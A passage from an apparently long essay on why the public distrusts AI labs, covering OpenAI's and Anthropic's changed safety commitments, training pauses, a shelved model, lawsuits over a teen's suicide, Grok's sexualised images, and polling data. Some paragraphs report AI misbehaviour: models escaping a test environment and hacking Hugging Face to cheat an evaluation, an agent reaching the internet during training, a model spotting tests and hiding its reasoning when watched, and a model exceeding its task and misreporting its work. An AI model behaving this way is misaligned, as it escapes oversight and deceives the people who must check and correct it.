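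Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune soon reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years, but dissolving the team made it much harder for the company to argue that it could catch up in the remaining three.

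Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later the same month, but he had been in an excellent position to know what his team received. Others who had left agreed with him. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, who said he had not signed up to put things out into the world and fix them afterwards. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but this did not answer the complaint about computing power.

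In 2025 OpenAI made its safety promises depend partly on what its competitors do. It changed its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce any adjustment.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause alone

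Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy became the main evidence for Anthropic's reputation as the careful lab, because it committed the company to stop even when stopping might be very expensive. The third version removed that commitment in February 2026.

| | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic will not train or release models above set levels of risk | No general commitment to stop |
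| If competitors carry on | Anthropic pauses anyway | Anthropic may carry on too |
| When Anthropic would delay | When a model reaches a set level before the required safeguards are ready | Mainly when its leaders think it is well ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant |

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

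This argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. Anthropic had hoped that other labs and governments would adopt similar rules, and it was reasonable to change the plan when they mostly did not. But a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do is only useful when competitors don't stop, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation came closer.

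Anthropic did this openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, so "broke a promise" is too strong. On Hawley's account of trust, though, the damage is much the same, because people who relied on the commitment can no longer do so, however well they think of Amodei.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, never thought highly of Anthropic's old safety policy. She says the company has always focused on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary harm from current models. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes Anthropic as dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

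Labs have also revised promises other than their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

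Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause caused significant costs and delays to research, and that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Altman presented the pause as keeping an earlier commitment to step in when capabilities outpaced safety.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers didn't report that the model was dangerous, but they told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether it was safe. A lab that releases a model in these circumstances is treating uncertainty about its safety as permission to release it.

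On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline reached the internet during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI admitted its safety case, the evidence-based argument that the work was safe, had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until it could confirm that the gap was closed and test the system further.

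OpenAI also seems to have missed one of its own targets. In August it said that staff should halt an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The monitor worked, but the people or procedures behind it were too slow, which need not imply bad faith.

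On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. It had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the original report did not identify them. The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI is struggling to make a model that is persistent but stays within its limits, since an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through limits.

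Some observers looked for other motives. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) discussed Altman's talk of an industry-wide safety pause alongside a shortage of computing power that had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of chips loses less by slowing its training. But the shortage can't explain why OpenAI withheld a finished model it could have sold.

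### How a shelved release should change an observer's mind

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it showed some caution but also revealed that it had built a model that failed the company's own tests. An observer who considers only the caution or only the failure leaves out part of the evidence, and a simple calculation can take account of both.

Suppose an observer doesn't know whether a lab is careful, or whether it is skilled at making models safe. A careful lab withholds 90% of the models that fail its tests, while a careless one withholds 30%. If the lab is skilled, 10% of its models fail, and if it is unskilled, 40% do. The observer thinks the lab has a 50% chance of being careful and a 50% chance of being skilled, and that care and skill are unrelated. The table shows the chance that the lab withholds any given model.

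| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9% | 36% |
| Careless | 3% | 12% |

The lab now shelves a model. The four figures add up to 60, and careful labs account for 45 of that, so the observer should raise their estimate that the lab is careful from 50% to 75%. Skilled labs account for only 12, so the estimate that it is skilled should fall from 50% to 20%. The observer should therefore trust the lab's integrity more and its competence less.

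The most important risk to the public is that the lab's next model will fail its tests and be released anyway. The chance of this was 10% beforehand (a 25% chance of failing times a 40% chance that the lab releases a failed model) and is 8.5% afterwards (34% times 25%). The higher chance of failing nearly cancels out the lower chance of release, so the observer should feel only slightly safer.

The result depends heavily on whether a careless lab would also have shelved the model. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work, and a coding agent's customers would dislike that even if they didn't care about safety. If a careless lab would shelve 80% of such models for commercial reasons, the chance that the lab is careful rises only to 53%, while the chance that it is skilled still falls to 20%. The risk from the next model then rises from about 4% to 5%. A shelved release is much better evidence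 of integrity when customers would never have noticed the fault.

A lab that has never shelved a model doesn't deserve much credit either. On the original figures, an observer who sees no shelved model should lower the chance that the lab is careful from 50% to 46%, because some careless labs release their failures instead of shelving them. This assumes that the tests work. Astra could often recognise a test, so a pass is weaker evidence than it used to be, and a lab that catches a bad model has at least shown that its tests can catch one.

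The invented percentages matter less than judging OpenAI's competence separately from its willingness to hold back a model. After September, people who already doubted its competence had good reason to doubt it more, while those who thought it would release anything had reason to reconsider. The release of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, however, supported the view that it would.

### What employees told Axios

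On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries. Models rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors.

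These doubts are mainly about competence, and the people who hold them have seen models that outsiders haven't. Some also doubted their employers' integrity. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that multiple employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and thought these executives had become "out of touch" with how serious the risks were.

Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news report but a small part of two companies with thousands of staff. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a journalist. The report shows serious doubt inside both labs, but not how common it is. Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

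OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The spokesperson is right that internal models can be unsafe, as the Hugging Face hack showed when models escaped from a test. But this adds to the employees' worry, because a promise about releases covers only part of the risk if a model is dangerous before release.

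David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned from the company around the start of October. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that new rules would not be enough unless the culture changed. According to thezvi, Robinson worries mostly about ordinary carelessness rather than extinction. His criticism is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because he led the writing of the documents in which OpenAI made its case for safety.

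### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. It was the same organisation whose statement on extinction Amodei had signed in 2023. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) and The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quote most of the text, which amounts to this argument:

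1. Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control.
2. It is racing to build such AI first.
3. It uses its image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public.
4. Meanwhile it has quietly weakened its safety commitments and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.
5. So Anthropic is not a safe AI company, and people must reject its reckless attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

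Anthropic would accept the first premise, and its own filing gives good support to the second. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and that Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Anthropic did weaken its commitments, but it did so openly. It published the new policy, and the press covered it widely. The evidence on its lobbying is mixed. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices leaked in September, and it would have overridden much state law on AI safety. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that any override should be narrow and come with a strong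 national standard, and said the company would revise the text. Anthropic had also supported SB 53 in California when other labs were resisting state rules.

Even if every premise is true, whether the conclusion follows depends on what "safe" means. If it means safer than other labs, the premises don't support the conclusion, because they don't compare Anthropic with any other lab. If it means safe enough, the argument also needs the premise that no company can be safe while it races to build self-improving AI. Anyone who accepts that premise should also reject OpenAI. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

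The organisers singled out Anthropic because it had cultivated a responsible image more carefully than any other developer, and they objected most to the gap between that image and its behaviour. Judging labs by this gap is lenient towards those that never promised much, such as xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, even though the Future of Life Institute gave all three failing grades on safety in the summer of 2026.

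About 80 prominent people signed at first, and more than 1,000 had signed within a week. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wants AI development to slow down. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, is a leading voice of accelerationism, the movement to advance AI as fast as possible. He presumably doesn't object to racing itself, and may care more about the charges of gaining power and shaping regulation. The number of signatures is therefore a better measure of opposition to Anthropic than of agreement about what is wrong with it. Some signatories also have interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival lab xAI.

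In the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, the organisers said safety groups had rarely criticised Anthropic before because its leadership was almost the only funder of such groups and researchers feared losing money or jobs. The claim is sweeping, but if it is even partly true, the groups' earlier silence was weak evidence that Anthropic deserved its reputation.

### Anthropic's defence and the six-week delay

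Amodei had already answered similar charges in October, when Calvin of Encode published a list of nine complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published by thezvi, includes his reply. The reply centers on a "race to the top", in which a lab at the frontier shows that responsible practices are possible and so pushes its competitors to copy them. Amodei thinks this works much better from the frontier, so he has to keep building powerful models.

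Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then it offered them only to a limited group of partners for cyberdefence, and he believes the delay lost it a significant part of its several-month lead. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei accepted that some of the incidents on Calvin's list "could have been handled better", including a letter to Congress that played down cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

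The Mythos delay is probably the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. It lasted four months despite clear customer demand and gave other companies time to repair their systems. Thezvi agrees that several of the choices listed here were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them. The list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but it does not show that the company could control a much more capable model, which is the other half of the suspicion.

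On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original date and won't see the new one. But the article also gives a reason to believe the delay happened. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed the training by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The article is more persuasive when it argues that the delay cost Anthropic little, since the company released new models ten days before its shares began trading and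 the delay affected no product that customers were waiting for.

A six-week delay to one training run doesn't necessarily postpone dangerous capabilities by six weeks, because the lab can continue other research during the delay and make up some of the lost time later. The actual postponement could be only two or three days.

That would be a good reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic has slowed the race, but a weaker one to Amodei, whose stated purpose was to make one model's training more secure and better aligned. Six weeks of extra work on that could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. But if the delay set Anthropic back so little, it would also be a small sacrifice, and an observer should give it less weight than the four months for Mythos.

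Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time, or why he would then stop. The 2023 policy was at least meant to settle both points in advance, with set risk levels and a rule for what would happen when a model reached them. Since February, the decision to stop has depended much more on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

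## Suspicion about harm to users, creators and workers

The lab employees who spoke to Axios worried about models that outsiders had never seen. Most of the public judges AI companies by everyday concerns, such as fake videos, jobs and electricity bills.

### The reasons people give

In its May 2026 survey, Morning Consult listed 16 criticisms of US AI companies and asked people which they agreed with. It published the results as its own research and named no outside sponsor. Laughlin reports that the two most common choices were misinformation (39%) and jobs (38%). Only 20% saw a real risk that AI companies' products would end human civilisation.

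Some of these criticisms are about the labs, and others are about AI itself. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether the complaint would remain if a public body, such as a national laboratory, had built the same model. Complaints about fake videos would remain, because a forger could use a government's model as easily as Google's, but complaints that a lab puts its shareholders first would not, because a national laboratory has none. The table applies this test to nine of the statements.

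| Criticism of US AI companies | Agree | Would it remain with a public body? |
|---|---|---|
| People have used their products to spread misinformation | 39% | Yes |
| Their products threaten jobs | 38% | Yes |
| They dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk | 33% | Only if the public body did so too |
| They collect and misuse personal data | 33% | Only if the public body did so too |
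| They train AI on people's data without clear consent | 32% | Partly |
| They put profit above the public good | 31% | No |
| They waste electricity and water | 29% | Mostly |
| Untrustworthy people run them | 28% | No |
| Their products may end human civilisation | 20% | Yes |

The test is imperfect, because public bodies can be careless or dishonest too. Someone who fears mass surveillance might prefer a company to build the model.

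Across all 16 statements, people were as ready to criticise the companies' behaviour (nine statements) as the effects of their products (seven), with average agreement of 30% for each. Many people had no firm view of the companies' leaders. Of those surveyed, 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run these firms and 12% agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, so at least 60% chose neither.

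The polling firm co/efficient got similar answers from 1,566 registered voters that month. When asked to describe how AI could help or harm them, 34% mentioned job loss and 32% mentioned misinformation, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Veleonis, which advises business and political leaders on public opinion, released the poll jointly with co/efficient, and they named no other sponsor. Both firms sell advice to organisations with image problems, so an alarming result could help them win clients.

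When asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of the voters chose none or were unsure. Google was the company chosen most often, at 10%.

Anthropic paid for the third poll, the YouGov survey of late 2025, which asked about fears of AI rather than about companies. In it, 64% of respondents were worried about job loss, 56% about becoming unable to think without AI, and 52% about misinformation. These figures are higher partly because people could pick any number of fears and "somewhat worried" was enough to count. Jobs and misinformation were near the top in all three polls, despite their different sponsors and questions, so the finding is fairly secure.

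AI researchers have somewhat different complaints, including the industry's influence over research priorities, training on people's work without permission, and hype. The lab employees who have spoken out mostly fear losing control of future models. Nobody appears to have shown researchers Morning Consult's list, so it is not known how many share the public's reasons. But researchers' complaints tend to depend on knowing how the labs work, while the public mostly objects to what AI does to ordinary people.

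### Books taken for training

In August 2024 three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude without permission or payment. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that on 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without permission. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought. But he refused to excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate websites, and ordered a trial over them.

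Anthropic settled first, for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before fees, which implies roughly 500,000 works. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers only Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025, and not anything Claude writes. Anthropic did not admit liability, and it stressed that the court had found its method of training lawful.

Anthropic's summary of the ruling is accurate but leaves out the half about how Anthropic got the books, which is much better evidence about the lab. Alsup's order quotes Amodei as wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring them properly. Anthropic later bought print books and scanned them, so it could have obtained training text without piracy. A public body would have had the same choice. The $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay is about eight days' revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, although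 it was a far bigger share of revenue at the time of the agreement.

The broader complaint, that labs train on people's work without asking, would still partly apply if the labs were public. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator loses the same amount whoever owns it. But the law takes some account of who is copying and why. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that non-commercial research that doesn't reproduce the works is likely to be fair use, while copying pirated works to make competing content is unlikely to be. A public laboratory that trained the same model for research might therefore have a stronger defence than Anthropic.

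Courts have not settled the question for chatbots. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour because the thirteen authors who sued had too little evidence that its models would harm the market for their books. He added that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, deciding against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had copied a competitor's summaries of court opinions. But Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that ROSS's tool only retrieved existing passages, so the decision leaves open how courts will treat models that write something new. OpenAI's own case was still awaiting a ruling in early November.

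### A teenager's death and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August for wrongful death, negligence and supplying a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

The lawyer Eliza Orlins reviews the Raines' complaint in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. According to Orlins, the Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

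OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argued that he had broken its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about suicide, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

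The two sides' figures are compatible. A message that gives a helpline number also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions must include some attempts to help. Outsiders can't work out how many because the conversations are sealed.

The courts have established very little so far. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combines the Raines' suit with several others. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) shows that the judge was still appointing lead lawyers in August. Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

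On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and a month later it introduced parental controls. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though Thubron notes that the company soon relaxed some restrictions on conversations about mental health. The speed of these changes suggests some concern for users, but it also shows that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer sooner. Only 13% of people surveyed by Morning Consult agreed that AI companies respond quickly when their products cause harm.

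Even a chatbot built by a health ministry could fail a suicidal teenager, because language models tend to go along with their users. Suspicion of OpenAI in particular therefore depends on choices the Raines allege it made. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block people who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The Raines also allege that OpenAI took self-harm off its list of forbidden topics in February 2025.

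If a court confirms these allegations, they will be evidence about the lab, but not necessarily evidence that it acted out of greed. OpenAI might have believed that refusing to talk about suicide would mean abandoning people who have nobody else to tell. Its internal discussions at the time would show whether it believed this.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added a button to Musk's social network X that let users edit other people's pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Within days, users were making sexualised images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press estimates were lower, at around 1.8 million.

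In June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised images without their consent. His report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), is the best account of what happened. Dufresne took no position on how many images there were, but concluded that they existed, which the companies did not deny.

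The companies argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. Dufresne rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. The users who asked for the images were to blame, but that doesn't excuse a company that made the images easy to produce.

Dufresne has no power to issue orders, though X and xAI agreed to send him quarterly reports and independent audits of their safeguards. In March a Dutch court went further and banned Grok from generating images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a fine of €100,000 a day for noncompliance. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI had told the court it could not stop all abuse and should not be punished for what malicious users did. In July xAI sued one such user.

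The question of intent is still open. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over sexualized images, including xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, as alleging that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" meant to attract users to a product that was behind its rivals. Jones also argues that limiting image generation to paying users in January merely made the abuse profitable. The company said that such images are abhorrent and that it promptly tightened its protections once "bad actors" found ways around them.

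Jones's strongest evidence is probably the instructions xAI itself published for Grok. According to the lawsuit, xAI told Grok in them to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, and the European Commission had not finished its own investigation by early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

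Comparing xAI with other labs is more useful here than comparing it with a public body. Jones argues that most major developers had designed their image tools to prevent this kind of abuse. If so, xAI could have done the same, and the complaint is mainly about the company. That makes the Grok case stronger evidence of a lab's lack of concern for others than the Raine case is so far, though it is weaker evidence about labs in general because, on Jones's account, most other major developers had tried to prevent such abuse.

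### Electricity and local opposition to data centres

In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported it. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 72% of the opponents mentioned electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs. In co/efficient's poll, only 33% of voters said they would oppose a nearby project regardless of the details. The two polls asked different questions, but they suggest that many opponents might accept a data centre on the right terms.

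Most of these objections would apply equally to a public body. Training the same model in a government data centre would use as much electricity and make as much noise. Public ownership might not reassure the neighbours much either, since 83% of co/efficient's respondents distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly.

A lab can also harm people who live near its data centres. In 2024 xAI opened a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air pollution permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in spring 2025 and alleged that they broke federal law and polluted nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods. xAI said it was complying with the law, and local officials had said that temporary turbines didn't need permits in their first year. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

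Everyone agrees that xAI ran the turbines without permits. The disagreement is over whether it needed them. Any data centre of that size needs a lot of power, but xAI chose to start before it had a permit or enough power from the grid. People in Memphis who objected were complaining about xAI's haste as well as how much electricity AI uses.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each responded to complaints about costs by promising that their data centres would not raise other customers' electricity bills. Residents could check this promise more easily than most of the labs' safety promises, because a utility's charges are usually public.

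### Forecasts of job losses

Lab executives have predicted some of the job losses that people fear. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He said the companies building AI had a duty to be honest about what was coming.

A forecast of mass unemployment like Amodei's could damage trust whether or not people believe it. A young accountant who believes him may resent him for building technology that will take her job, and one who doesn't may think he is exaggerating to impress investors. But if he sincerely expects it, keeping quiet would be worse, so it would be unfair to treat every warning as evidence of bad faith.

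The employment evidence from 2026 is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

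None of this comes close to the unemployment Amodei described, although his five-year forecast runs until 2030. The American and French figures fit his predictions about entry-level work better than those about overall unemployment. It is too early to accuse him of exaggerating, and people starting their careers have some reason to take him seriously.

The public is already more pessimistic than these studies' findings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Amodei made his forecast between the two polls, but the timing is weak evidence that it caused the rise, because much else happened in those eleven months, including layoffs that employers attributed to AI. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether such forecasts reduce trust in the labs.

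Some of this worry seems to be a feeling about AI more than an estimate of the risk. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 56% of voters were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Mentioning AI apparently made people more anxious about job loss.

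Job losses are weak evidence about the labs, because a translator could lose the same work to a model built by a public body. A public body might, however, release the model more slowly or share the profits with the people it displaces. Anthropic has published proposals for governments to support displaced workers, but taxpayers would bear the cost unless the labs helped to pay. Suspicion of the labs is more reasonable when it concerns who will gain from the change. When Quinnipiac asked whether the organisations leading AI development represented people's interests, 5% said yes and 47% said no.

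## Which causes fit the evidence

No single cause explains both how little people trust AI labs and how that trust has changed. Fear of AI helps explain why AI companies are less popular than other technology firms, but not why people prefer some labs to others. Party loyalty explains much of the recent split between Democrats and Republicans, though independents seem to have lost trust too. The labs' conduct best fits the differences in trust between companies, but most people know too little about any one lab for its conduct to change national trust figures much.

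### Five explanations and their predictions

In August 2026, Amodei replied to a critic who had blamed his warnings for turning the public against AI (Fortune, 2026). In his post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he called the problem "a crisis of trust". He thought that ordinary people always suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that the causes go back decades. In his view, an advertising campaign would not help, but "actually curing cancer" would.

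This explanation is convenient for Amodei, because a suspicion that began decades ago can't be Anthropic's fault. He did accept one criticism, that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. But delivering a benefit such as a cure for cancer would mostly be evidence of a lab's competence, and someone who doubted its goodwill could still expect it to overcharge for the drug.

Others blame social media in particular. The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) quotes Russell Brandom of TechCrunch, who argued that people's experience of social media is a big reason they resist the technology companies' plans for AI.

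Older distrust is one of five explanations that can be tested, because each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The labs' conduct | Trust differs between labs and changes after they behave well or badly |
| Older distrust of technology companies and institutions | Trust is lowest in long-established firms and changes slowly |
| Party loyalty | Trust changes when politicians embrace or attack a lab, mostly among people who follow a party |
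| Fear of AI itself | Trust in all labs falls together as worry rises |
| More people forming an opinion | Fewer people answer "don't know", and trust and distrust can rise together |

Amodei's explanation fits the evidence on established firms poorly. In January 2026 the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked 1,029 voters about companies in 13 industries. Technology companies were the most popular, with favourable views exceeding unfavourable ones by 60 points. Social media companies were at +7 and AI companies at −9. Americans apparently don't dislike technology companies as such, although they may like a company without trusting it.

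Veleonis found a similar split in the co/efficient poll of May 2026. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by 20 points on average, and viewed Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and X/xAI negatively. The social media version of the argument could explain the results for Meta and X, and Facebook already came last among American companies in the surveys of 2018 and 2019. It is less convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, unless people assume that new companies will behave as Facebook did. Distrust that goes back decades also changes slowly, so it can't explain why trust rose for most of 2025 and then fell.

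### ChatGPT in different countries

Laughlin compares net trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries. In April 2026, it was 72.5 in India, 18.0 in the United States and 3.0 in Canada. The table gives the change over the previous year for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in seven of the 15 countries with published changes.

| Country | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | +11.0 | +19.6 |
| India | +9.9 | +22.3 |
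| Brazil | +8.2 | +29.3 |
| United Kingdom | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| United States | −1.4 | +6.0 |
| Canada | −3.1 | +0.5 |
| Australia | −6.5 | +3.2 |

OpenAI has the same managers and much the same product everywhere, so its conduct alone can't explain a rise of nearly ten points in India and a fall of 6.5 points in Australia. Its conduct could still matter if Australians hear more about lawsuits against the company than Indians do. Fear of AI is also a poor explanation for the Australian figures, because it should have hurt Gemini too.

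Laughlin concludes that distrust is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. Trust in ChatGPT averages 9.7 in the four surveyed, about 30 points below the rest. But it is about as low in Sweden (10.5) and the Netherlands (10.0), and it rose in Britain. Wealth may matter more than language. The makeup of the samples could also explain part of the difference, since online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss people without good internet access. In the United States, net trust in AI brands is 23.7 among people earning over $100,000 and 7.8 among those earning under $50,000, so a sample of well-off Indians might be more trusting than Indians overall.

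Growth in the share of people with an opinion fits the large rises in trust best. In Japan, the shares of people using ChatGPT and Gemini each grew by more than 15 points in a year, and trust rose too. The same process could account for Gemini's rise in America. In March and April 2026, 38% of Americans trusted Gemini, 15% distrusted it and the rest had no opinion. If people who form an opinion always divide in that ratio, each extra 10 points of opinion adds about 4.3 points of net trust. Gemini's six-point gain would then require only 14% of Americans to have formed an opinion during the year, even if nobody who already had one came to think better of Google.

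### Democrats and Republicans change places

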